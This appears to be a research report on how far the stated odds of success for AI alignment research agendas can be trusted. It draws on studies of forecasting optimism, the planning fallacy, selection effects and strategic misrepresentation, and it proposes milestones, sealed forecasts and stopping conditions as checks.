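Two committees that reviewed the same papers reached different decisions on 23% of them, according to Rastogi and colleagues. If each committee accepts about a quarter of papers, a paper accepted by the first has only about a 55% chance of being accepted by the second. So even an author who knew that one committee would accept a paper should have given it little more than even odds with another.

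Predictions up to 35% matched the actual acceptance rates quite well. Above 35%, predictions had no correlation with acceptance, so a paper whose author said 90% did no better than one whose author said 50%. Perhaps authors who expect rejection know of a real weakness in the paper. Low predictions were rare, with fewer than 15% of all predictions below 40%.

Experienced authors predicted a little better than others, but still worse than if they had always given the acceptance rate. On the simpler Brier scale, where lower is better, always saying 25%, the acceptance rate, would have scored about 0.19. Authors whom the conference had invited to review papers scored 0.36, and those it had invited to oversee reviewers scored 0.33, a difference that could be due to chance. Authors with neither invitation did worse than both groups.

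Authors submitted only about 27% of the possible predictions, and some may have exaggerated in case their answers leaked, although the organisers had promised confidentiality. *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (2024) cites a second study, of an engineering education conference, that also found authors were too optimistic about their submissions.

### Late theses and the planning fallacy

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, studied why people expect to finish their own projects on time even when they know that most similar projects have run late. They asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing a thesis when they would submit it. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5. Fewer than a third finished by the date they had given. These averages leave out four students who still hadn't submitted two semesters later.

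The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and only 48.7% had finished by that date. Anyone who, like Wentworth, adds a margin for delays to an inside view may therefore add too little, even if the margin feels generous.

The predictions were still informative. Students who expected to take longer usually did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. Such forecasts could help a funder judge which project would finish first, even if every date was too early.

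In a second study, students named tasks they meant to complete within a week. They were 74% certain of finishing their academic tasks by the time they predicted, but did so only 37% of the time. The researchers told some students that the purpose was to check their accuracy. This made no difference, so the students apparently believed their forecasts.

In a third study, students thought aloud while making their predictions. About 71% of their thoughts were about how they would do the work, 3% were about possible problems and 7% were about past experience. They gave more temporary and specific reasons for their own late projects than for a friend's. If an illness delayed one project, for example, that delay seems irrelevant to the next, although something else may delay that one.

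Buehler and colleagues then tried to correct the bias, using a computer exercise that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks.

| What students did before predicting | Finished by the predicted time | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing special | 29% | 1.8 days |
| Recalled when they had finished similar work | 38% | 2.0 days |
| Recalled it and worked out what it implied for this exercise | 60% | 1.9 days |

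Remembering past tasks made no significant difference unless the students also applied what they remembered to the new one. Applying it removed the optimism but left the predictions just as far from the truth on average, because they were now as likely to be too late as too early. Similarly, a general correction to alignment researchers' odds could make them right on average without helping anyone choose between agendas.

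Outsiders can make the opposite mistake. In the last of the studies, students who predicted when someone else would finish the exercise overestimated the time. So a critic's lower estimate of an agenda's chance of success may also be biased. *Backward planning* reviews later research, which has found that people underestimate completion times for many kinds of personal, academic and work tasks.

### Founders and clinical researchers

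Business founders, like the leaders of an alignment agenda, commit years to a project that may well fail. *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988) surveyed 2,994 people in the United States who had recently started or bought a business. On average, they gave their own business 8.1 chances in 10 of succeeding and similar businesses 5.9 in 10. A third gave their own business 10 in 10. Owners with more relevant experience and money were hardly more optimistic than the rest.

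Earlier statistics suggested that fewer than half of businesses last more than five years under the same owner, but Cooper and colleagues didn't check what happened to the businesses in their survey. Their question also gave no deadline or definition of success. An owner who sells at a profit has succeeded, though the business is counted as discontinued in the statistics. The owners' ratings of similar businesses are better evidence of bias. If the sample was typical, the average rating for those businesses should have been about equal to the average rating owners gave their own, yet 68% of owners rated their own chances higher and only 5% rated them lower.

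*Forecasting Errors of New Venture Survival* (Hyytinen, Lahtonen and Pajarinen, 2014) compared founders' forecasts with actual outcomes in the United States and Finland. Founders in both countries were too optimistic on average, and their forecasts barely distinguished the firms that survived from those that closed. About a quarter of the founders gave no estimate for a typical firm, the starting point for an outside view. An earlier working paper by the same economists, *Entrepreneurial optimism and survival* (2012), found that a small group of founders had unbiased expectations.

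Clinical trials are closer to alignment research because the forecasters are scientists testing their own ideas. Benjamin, Hey and colleagues invited the leaders of 4,443 newly registered trials to make forecasts, and 740 did so (*Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, 2022). The results arrived at different times for different questions.

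| Event | Trials with a result | Average forecast | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistically significant result in favour of the treatment | 104 | 59.6% | 43.3% |
| Trial recruits as many patients as planned | 281 | 78.8% | 42.7% |
| Trial closes by the planned date | 536 | 72.2% | 13.4% |

The leaders were much better at forecasting their trials' results than whether the trials would close on time. In a random pair of trials, one with a positive result and one without, the leader of the positive trial had given the higher forecast about three times in four. Forecasts of closing on time were little better than chance. The criteria were strict, since a trial that closed one day late or one patient short counted as a failure, but the leaders knew what they had planned.

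If alignment researchers make similar errors, their estimates may be least reliable about whether the work will be finished in time. A proponent might judge fairly well whether a theory is sound but be far too confident that it will be ready before superhuman AI.

### A funder's low forecasts

Most of these forecasts were for events the forecaster thought likely. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, have made more forecasts of unlikely events. When they recommend a grant, they write predictions such as a 70% chance that the recipient will have staff in two more countries by a certain date. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) analyses the 743 predictions that staff had scored as true or false.

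The staff were reasonably well calibrated overall. Of the 44 events they gave a chance of 10% or less, 5 happened. Their average forecast for those events was about 6%, so they expected between two and three. Even if 6% was exactly right, five or more would happen about one time in eight, so this isn't strong evidence that they were too pessimistic. Only 5 of the 8 events they considered more than 90% likely happened.

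These results are more encouraging than the others, but they are weaker evidence of how accurately people judge their own projects. The staff were mostly forecasting other people's work, and the events they rated unlikely were not necessarily grant successes. They also chose their own questions and usually scored the answers themselves. Only 13% of the predictions were about events four or more years away.

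Staff had left 115 predictions unassessed for reasons that included vague wording and unmet conditions. Another 57 had no end date, so nobody could ever mark them false. The same is true of Leike's 85% and Christiano's 50-50 in 2021. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for the track record of forecasts at least ten years ahead and found that many were too imprecise to judge.

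### Applying the errors to a 10% estimate

There are at least two ways to correct a proponent's stated probability using the average error from one of these studies, and they can give different results. One divides the probability by the factor by which people overestimated it. The other does the same to the odds, p / (1 − p). For the NeurIPS papers, the average prediction was 67.7%, and 27% of the predictions were for papers that the conference accepted, so the first method divides the probability by 2.5 and the second divides the odds by 5.7.

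| Source of the correction | 10% after correcting the probability | 10% after correcting the odds |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS papers | 4.0% | 1.9% |
| Students' academic tasks | 5.0% | 2.2% |
| Trials: positive result | 7.3% | 5.4% |
| Trials: recruitment | 5.4% | 2.2% |
| Trials: closing on time | 1.9% | 0.7% |

The corrected estimates differ by a factor of ten, and the studies give no reason to prefer one method. Both methods may also be wrong for low estimates, since the NeurIPS authors' low estimates needed little correction and Open Philanthropy's low forecasts were, if anything, too low.

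I think a proponent who says 10% deserves more trust than these averages suggest, because they have resisted the usual temptation to predict success. But alignment researchers have no known success rate to start from, whereas the NeurIPS authors had a known acceptance rate. The studies are more directly relevant to a proponent who says 85% or "better than 50/50", and they suggest lowering those estimates substantially.

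### Why the alignment record can't settle it

These estimates could be tested by collecting alignment agendas whose proponents gave them a 10% chance of success and counting how many succeed. Suppose there are 20 independent agendas and all of them fail. The probability of this is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, if each had a 10% chance, and 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, if the proponents were overconfident and each had only a 2% chance. The failures are therefore about 5.5 times as likely if the true chance was 2% rather than 10% (a likelihood ratio of 5.5).

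| Agendas, all failed | Probability if each had a 10% chance | Probability if each had a 2% chance | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 90% | 1.5 |
| 10 | 35% | 82% | 2.3 |
| 20 | 12% | 67% | 5.5 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 36% | 71 |

Someone who initially considered success rates of 10% and 2% equally likely would be about 70% confident in the lower rate after 10 failures and 85% confident after 20. That is useful evidence, but someone with good reasons to trust the proponents could reasonably keep trusting them. Exactly one success in 20 attempts would favor neither rate, because its probability is about 27% under both.

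The record so far is weak evidence of whether proponents are overconfident. Only a few have published a probability, their probabilities refer to different events, and most of their agendas are still running. The agendas also aren't independent. If 20 agendas all depend on neural networks being understandable in some way, which has a 20% chance, and each would then have a 50% chance of success, each has a 10% chance overall, but there is an 80% chance that all of them fail. If the shared requirement had only a 4% chance, each agenda would have a 2% chance, and the chance that all fail would be 96%. Twenty failures would then be only 1.2 times as likely if each agenda's chance were 2% rather than 10%, compared with 5.5 times if the agendas were independent, so the failures would be almost no evidence of overconfidence.

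### What a milestone can do

A milestone gives an earlier and more informative result. Vera, the invented researcher, gives her team a 10% chance of finding its honesty test in time. Her milestone might be detecting most of the lies that another team has trained a small model to tell. She thinks her team would reach it in 80% of the cases where the team eventually succeeds, and in 30% of those where it eventually fails.

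Out of 1,000 such projects, 100 would succeed and 900 would fail:

- Reached: 80 of the successes and 270 of the failures, so 80 / 350 ≈ 23% succeed
- Missed: 20 of the successes and 630 of the failures, so 20 / 650 ≈ 3% succeed

Reaching the milestone would more than double Vera's estimate, and missing it would cut the estimate by more than two-thirds. She would be able to revise her estimate after one result, perhaps within a year, without waiting for superhuman AI.

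How much she learns depends on the milestone she chooses.

| Milestone | Reached if the project will succeed | Reached if it will fail | Estimate if reached | Estimate if missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 80% | 12% | 3% |
| Vera's | 80% | 30% | 23% | 3% |
| Very hard | 30% | 2% | 63% | 7% |
| Unrelated to success | 50% | 50% | 10% | 10% |

Research groups often report results such as a paper or a working demonstration on an easy case. Most failing projects produce those too, so they should barely raise anyone's estimate that a project will succeed. A result that Vera has less than a 5% chance of reaching would be impressive, but missing it would teach her little.

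Critics are most likely to dispute the 30%. Someone who thinks 60% of failing projects would reach Vera's milestone should raise a 10% estimate only to about 13% when she reaches it. Asking sceptics for their figures before the result arrives is therefore worthwhile. A sceptic who accepts Vera's 80% and 30% can start from a much lower estimate and still agree with her on how strong the evidence is. If they start at 1%, they would go up to 2.6% if she reaches the milestone and down to 0.3% if she doesn't.

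The planning fallacy complicates this, because successful projects also run late. Suppose Vera's date is too early, so that her team would reach the milestone on time in only 40% of the cases where it succeeds and 10% of those where it fails. Missing the date should then lower her estimate only to about 7%, not 3%. The clinical trials suggest that setting the date too early would be a common mistake, since far more of them produced a positive result than closed on time. A later date would test more clearly whether the approach works, but would leave less time before the final deadline.

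### What to write down beforehand

An announcement of success is weaker evidence if Vera decides afterwards what counts as reaching the milestone. If there were an even chance, each time her team missed it, that she would say it was reached in spirit, she would announce success in 90 of the 100 successful projects and 585 of the 900 failures. After an announcement, a reader who knew about this habit should raise the estimate only to about 13%, while one who didn't would raise it to 23%.

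Before starting, then, Vera has to publish:

1. The final success event, its deadline and her current probability for it.
2. The milestone, its date and a test that somebody outside the team can apply.
3. Her probability of reaching it if the project will succeed, and if it will fail.
4. Who will judge the result, and what would make the forecast void, such as losing her funding.

The third item also provides a check on Vera's reasoning. Her figures imply a 35% chance of reaching the milestone (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3). If she expects to reach it 60% of the time, at least one figure is wrong. If she keeps the 10% and the 80%, her failing projects must reach it about 58% of the time rather than 30%, which makes the milestone much less informative than she claimed.

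She should also list every milestone in advance, including those she expects to miss, so that nobody hears only about the successes. GiveWell, which recommends charitable programmes to donors, already publishes similar forecasts about the milestones and outcomes of its grants, and has put some on Metaculus so that outsiders can add their own. A milestone list would also make ARC's 6-to-12-month forecast easier to judge.

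Milestones would also show how well a proponent forecasts their own work. If Vera gives each of ten unrelated milestones a 70% chance and reaches only three, that result is about 30 times as likely if her true rate was 30% as if it was 70%. The same ratio for ten failed agendas was only 2.3. A poor record would be a good reason to distrust her schedule, but a good record would be weaker support for her 10% estimate. The NeurIPS authors were accurate in one part of the scale and badly wrong in another, and forecasting next year's experiment is easier than forecasting whether a theory will work on a system that nobody has built.

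## Reasons to overstate or understate the odds

A proponent can sincerely state the wrong odds. Hope may have biased their estimate upward, or they may have joined the agenda because they happened to overestimate its chances, which is a selection effect. Other people state odds they don't believe. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) calls this strategic misrepresentation when it is deliberate and systematic, and classes it as lying. There is no evidence that any proponent in the five cases has done this.

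### Who joins an agenda

Suppose an agenda has a 5% chance of success, and ten researchers independently estimate that chance at 1%, 2%, 3%, 4%, 4%, 5%, 6%, 7%, 8% and 10%. The average is 5%, so the group has no bias. But only the two researchers with the highest estimates join the agenda, and their average is 9%. A funder who asks the agenda's members will hear almost double the real chance, although nobody has exaggerated. The eight who didn't join average 4%, so asking only outsiders gives an answer that is too low, though the error is smaller.

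The effect grows with the number of people who consider joining. If 100 researchers made errors of the same typical size and the two most optimistic joined, those two would average about 11%. ARC has a small staff and recruits from a field of hundreds, so the effect could matter a lot there.

A single person's choice can have the same effect. Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, shows that someone who picks the action that seems most likely to succeed will probably pick one whose chances they overestimated. If a researcher compares five agendas, each with a real chance of 5%, and makes errors like those above, their estimate for the agenda they pick will average about 8%. Van den Steen adds that such people tend to credit success to their own choice and blame failure on outside causes, which would make the error harder to correct.

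Departures raise the average further. If five staff members put the odds of success at 20%, 15%, 10%, 10% and 0%, their average is 11%. When the one who said 0% leaves, as Matolcsi left ARC, the average rises to almost 14% without anyone changing their mind.

How much to discount the joiners' 9% depends on why their estimate is higher than the others'. They may have understood an idea that the other eight missed, so their estimate could be better than the group's. One way to check is to explain the joiners' reasons to the other eight and see whether they raise their estimates.

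Selection can also bring pessimists together, since people who campaign for a halt to AI development are likely to be those with the least confidence in alignment research. Selection may affect the whole field of AI safety too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which participants rated, from 1 to 5, their agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, while academics and engineers both averaged more than 3. Safety researchers have presumably studied the question more, but people who think the risk is small also have little reason to enter the field.

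### Pressure to state higher odds

The obvious reasons to sound confident are to win grants and attract recruits. Research on public works has examined how competition for money affects forecasts. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, studied 258 transport projects worth $90 billion. They concluded that error could not explain the underestimated costs and that lying was the best explanation. An article in ENR, a construction magazine, notes that overruns had stayed high for 70 years. Honest forecasters should have learned from them in that time. A traffic forecaster quoted in the article says that ministers press their advisers, who press the consultants, until the forecasts get "talked up".

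A comparison of railways with roads gives more direct evidence. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) explains that rail projects typically compete with one another for grants, while road money usually arrives as a block. In a study of 234 projects, "deliberately slanted forecasts" were a stated main cause of inaccurate traffic forecasts for 25% of the rail projects and none of the road projects. Railways attracted about half the expected passengers on average, while road forecasts had no such bias. But road planners get more practice, so the funding system may not explain the whole difference.

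Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui called these findings "fake news" and wanted to measure overruns from the budget at the time of contracting, which would make them smaller. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues replied in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (2018) that they used the earlier budget because officials had based the decision to build on it. They said the root cause of overruns was behavioural bias, whether deliberate or not, which is a weaker claim than the 2002 verdict of lying.

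Like railways, alignment agendas compete for grants, and their leaders get little feedback on earlier forecasts. According to the 2009 article, errors are likely to be largest when both conditions hold, but deception is likely mainly when someone else bears the consequences of failure. Founders who own most of their company also make large errors, most of which the article attributes to delusion. The leader of an alignment agenda falls between these cases, using other people's money but also committing years of their own career. Christiano says he is passing up many other options to lead ARC.

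Proponents may sincerely overestimate their odds because hope makes years of failed attempts easier to bear. *Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) models people who enjoy looking forward to good outcomes. The benefit of a little optimism typically grows in proportion to the bias, while the harm grows roughly with its square, so a small bias does more good than harm. On this account, someone might well believe 10% when the evidence supports 8%, but a belief of 85% would need another explanation. The harm can be much larger for an all-or-nothing decision, such as which agenda to spend ten years on, if the extra two points change the choice.

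### Pressure to state lower odds

Failure after a confident promise is embarrassing, while few people will complain that a successful researcher was too gloomy. This asymmetry can distort even a scoring rule designed to reward honesty. Suppose an audience judges a proponent by the Brier score but forgives three-quarters of the penalty if the project succeeds. Someone who believes the chance is 30% would then get the best expected score by stating:

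(0.3 × 0.25) / (0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7) ≈ 10%

If the audience will forgive any underestimate after a success, a proponent does best to state odds of zero. A low figure also makes the proponent look modest, which helps among colleagues who take high odds as a sign that someone hasn't understood the problem.

Some proponents may worry that high odds would make the public complacent. In his 2021 question-and-answer session, Christiano listed ways his research might turn out to have done harm, including that he might convince people to worry less about alignment and so reduce investment in it. Anyone who wants governments to halt AI development has a stronger reason to state low odds, because the case for a halt gets weaker as the chance of solving alignment rises.

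A low figure can also help with recruitment, because a small chance of a large reduction in risk can be worth more than a good chance of a small one. A 60% chance of removing 1% of takeover risk cuts the risk by 0.6% in expectation, while a 10% chance of removing half of it cuts it by 5%. Funders who expect most of their bets to fail may also find the lower figure easier to believe. They might treat a claim of 60% as a sign of poor judgement and privately replace it with 2%, but reduce a claim of 10% only to 5%, leaving the proponent who claimed less with the higher estimate.

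In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano calls the work a gamble and argues that if every safety project with similar resources were equally promising, some would succeed and greatly reduce the risk. With 20 independent projects, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88% if each has a 10% chance, but only 33% if each has a 2% chance. The argument therefore works with a low figure, but that figure still has to be roughly right. A recruiter probably does best by stating the highest odds the audience will believe, which for alignment researchers could easily be about 10%.

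### Do the motives explain the figures?

Christiano's 10% appears in a 2026 post that advertises for a chief of staff and an engineer to lead ARC's automation. He gave similar odds, 10–20%, in 2023, and under the 2026 post he volunteered one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC's. We would expect both if he believes the figure, but a shrewd recruiter might do the same because candour is persuasive. The evidence slightly favours sincerity, mainly because he also said that ARC's failure could become apparent within a year. Someone who only wanted to attract staff would have little reason to offer such an early test.

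In a reply to a commenter, he also gave his "own biased view" that ARC's agenda is the most promising way to achieve the goals of ambitious interpretability, though this remark wasn't about the 10%. In 2021 he had similarly said that he favoured one of his unpublished ideas "largely because I'm me". These remarks show that he knows about this bias, but he doesn't say how much he adjusts for it, so readers can't tell whether the 10% already includes a correction.

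MIRI's pessimism would help its campaign for a halt, but the pessimism seems to have led to the campaign rather than resulted from it. Soares gave an estimate of 5% in 2014, when MIRI was raising money for technical research, and MIRI gave up on its own main projects in 2020, more than three years before it made policy a priority. MIRI also called policy work "very unlikely to save us", although pessimism meant to promote the campaign would probably have come with high hopes for policy. The motive could still affect MIRI's later estimates, because an organisation that raises money by "raising an alarm" would find it hard to announce that alignment looked easier. A better test will be whether MIRI raises its estimate if there is good news. Soares did so once, after the Puerto Rico conference, but that was years before the move to policy.

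Companies that build AI have an interest in thinking that alignment is manageable. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Leike argues that Anthropic can improve its safeguards step by step as its models improve. Yudkowsky fears there won't be time for that. Leike may well be right, but a company that intends to keep releasing stronger models needs him to be. His record suggests he is sincere, since he resigned from OpenAI, publicly criticised it and remained optimistic afterwards. He also writes that aligning superintelligence is unsolved, which is unlikely to help Anthropic's marketing.

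The evidence is less favourable to OpenAI as a company. If it sincerely believed that a concerted effort would probably solve the problem, one would expect it to make that effort, but Kahn's sources say that the team never got close to the promised computing power. Perhaps the company believed its forecast but cared more about its products. To show that its optimism reflects belief rather than self-interest, a company would have to say in advance what evidence would make it pessimistic and what it would then stop doing.

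None of these motives shows that an estimate is wrong. If someone would say 10% whatever they believed, their statement contains no information, and a reader who thought the chance was 3% should still think so. Lowering it to 1% because the speaker benefits from a high estimate would be a mistake, unless people who benefit in this way usually make such claims about worse projects.

### What outsiders think

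Surveys depend less on one person's motives, but the ones found for this report measure promise or progress rather than the odds that a particular agenda will succeed. For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate areas of AI safety and security, and 53 did. Respondents rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce severe harm (importance) and that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable advances (tractability).

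| Area | Importance | Tractability | People rating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents, for comparison | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| Formal verification of AI systems | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11 |
| Embedded agency, a topic in agent foundations | 3.55 | 3.09 | 11 |
| Feature and circuit analysis, a part of interpretability | 3.43 | 3.17 | 6 or 7 |

Respondents considered eliciting latent knowledge one of eight areas that were highly important but not tractable with that amount of money and time. This is compatible with Christiano's 10%, because a long shot might need more than two years and still deserve funding. The researchers disagreed most about building verifiable and robust AI architectures, an area close to provable safety. The twelve ratings of its tractability had a variance of 2.97, compared with about 4 for an even split between the lowest and highest ratings, so the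 average combines nearly opposite opinions.

The survey respondents had interests too. O'Brien and colleagues recruited mainly by inviting people who had written important papers in each area, and told respondents to rate only what they knew. Self-selection should have made the ratings generous, yet respondents rated formal verification and embedded agency close to neutral on tractability, which counts somewhat against high odds for either. But respondents chose broad categories and then rated the areas within them, so many may have been rating other people's work in related areas.

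AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that the roughly 125 alignment researchers it surveyed in 2024 generally didn't think the field was on track to solve alignment. They were most excited about testing models and interpretability, less so about having AI solve the problem, and least about theoretical work, including provably safe designs. They also predicted one another's preferences well, which could reflect shared evidence or shared fashions. AE Studio suspects that researchers favour the popular areas partly because progress there is easier to measure and more prestigious.

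AE Studio does alignment work on neglected approaches, and says that most of what it might pursue would belong in the unpopular theoretical group. On its website, under the heading "Why this work", it now cites its survey finding that fewer than one in ten alignment researchers believe today's methods will solve alignment before AGI. A survey that showed confidence in existing methods would have weakened the case for AE Studio's own work. AE Studio also published the anonymised answers, so anyone who doubts its interpretation can recount them.

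In theory, a prediction market rewards people for correcting biased estimates, but only if there is enough money in it to make this worthwhile. Manifold's market *Will ARC's Heuristic Arguments research substantially advance AI alignment before 2027?* stood at 26% with only 51 units of play money behind it, so one person could have moved the price with a very small bet.

The market was also about a much easier event than the one Christiano gives 10%, though with an earlier deadline. It would resolve to "yes" if ARC's work produced a technique for verifying models that was the best available in some important respect, if failed research inspired such an advance, or even if Christiano publicly claimed that the research had substantially advanced alignment. Christiano could therefore decide the result of a market that is supposed to be an outside check on his optimism.

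Rivals know the subject better than most traders do, but they compete for the same staff and grants, and they may also soften their criticism to be polite. When someone asked Christiano in 2021 about Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda and related work, he called it a sensitive topic and asked readers not to take his half-formed thoughts too seriously. He didn't expect to apply its algorithms directly to alignment, and hoped mainly to learn something useful from the attempt. He thought it was probably less good than more directly applicable work, "though not by a huge factor". His answer is useful because Kosoy gave no odds herself, but it compares her work with work he prefers and can't be turned into a probability.

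Blunt critics of an agenda may agree with its proponents about the odds. One commenter under *Returning to ARC* was "pretty confident that this will fail", but a proponent who gives the agenda a 10% chance of success could say the same.

### Possible remedies

Some infrastructure funders adjust the forecasts they receive. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe how Britain's transport department adds a percentage to every cost estimate, based on past overruns for the same type of project. If it accepts an even chance of an overrun, it adds 15% for a road and 40% for a railway. This corrects for optimism without anyone having to judge whether it was honest. Funders of alignment research can't calculate such a correction, because no agenda has yet produced a complete solution.

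The article also recommends that promoters share the cost of any overrun, so that bad forecasts hurt them. It recommends that at least a third of the capital come from private investors who would lose it if the project failed. These measures should discourage deliberate exaggeration but do little about sincere bias, since a third of founders consider success certain even though they risk their own money.

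Changing when people give their estimates might help more. A funder could ask for a proponent's odds after approving the grant and keep the answer sealed until the deadline. The proponent then couldn't use the estimate to win that grant or attract recruits, though they might still think about the next grant. The funder should also record its own forecasts before deciding, as Open Philanthropy does, and include forecasts for the proposals it rejects. Funders pick the projects that look best to them, so their estimates for those projects will be too high for the same reason as the joiners' estimates.

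Staff who have left know the work from the inside and no longer need to defend it. In *David Matolcsi's Shortform*, Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, recalls having no answer when outsiders asked what it meant for an argument to have explained a behaviour. Such conversations usually reached a question of this kind within minutes, and he tended to avoid them "out of cowardice". Readers of ARC's public posts at the time could hardly have known this, though ARC later pointed them to his criticisms.

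People who leave because they have lost confidence are as unrepresentative as those who join because they are confident, and they also have a decision to justify. It would be better to ask everyone who leaves for their estimate of the odds, including those who leave for family reasons or a higher salary, and to ask the remaining staff too. The answers should be anonymous, since former employees may still need references.

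Bets make exaggeration expensive, but they work badly over long periods. Suppose a bet pays $100 if an agenda succeeds within ten years, and savings earn 5% a year. Someone who believes the chance is 10% expects the bet to pay $10 on average, but should pay only about $6 for it, because $6.14 in savings would grow to $10 by then. The price would make their 10% estimate look like 6%. If success depends on superhuman AI, money may also no longer matter when the bet pays out. Bets on results due within a year avoid most of these problems, as long as neither side can decide the outcome.

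Written conditions for stopping may be the most useful remedy, because they commit a proponent to an action. Christiano says that ARC is prepared to give up on methods that scale worse than training does. A funder could turn this into an agreement that ARC will return part of its grant if an outside judge finds that it can't explain certain small networks by a stated date. Someone who thinks the chance of success is 10% should expect to lose the money in most cases, and could accept that if the grant covers the cost of winding down. A proponent who had exaggerated the odds of an early result would have more reason to ask for a vague test or a later date, so the negotiation would give the funder some evidence before the research began.
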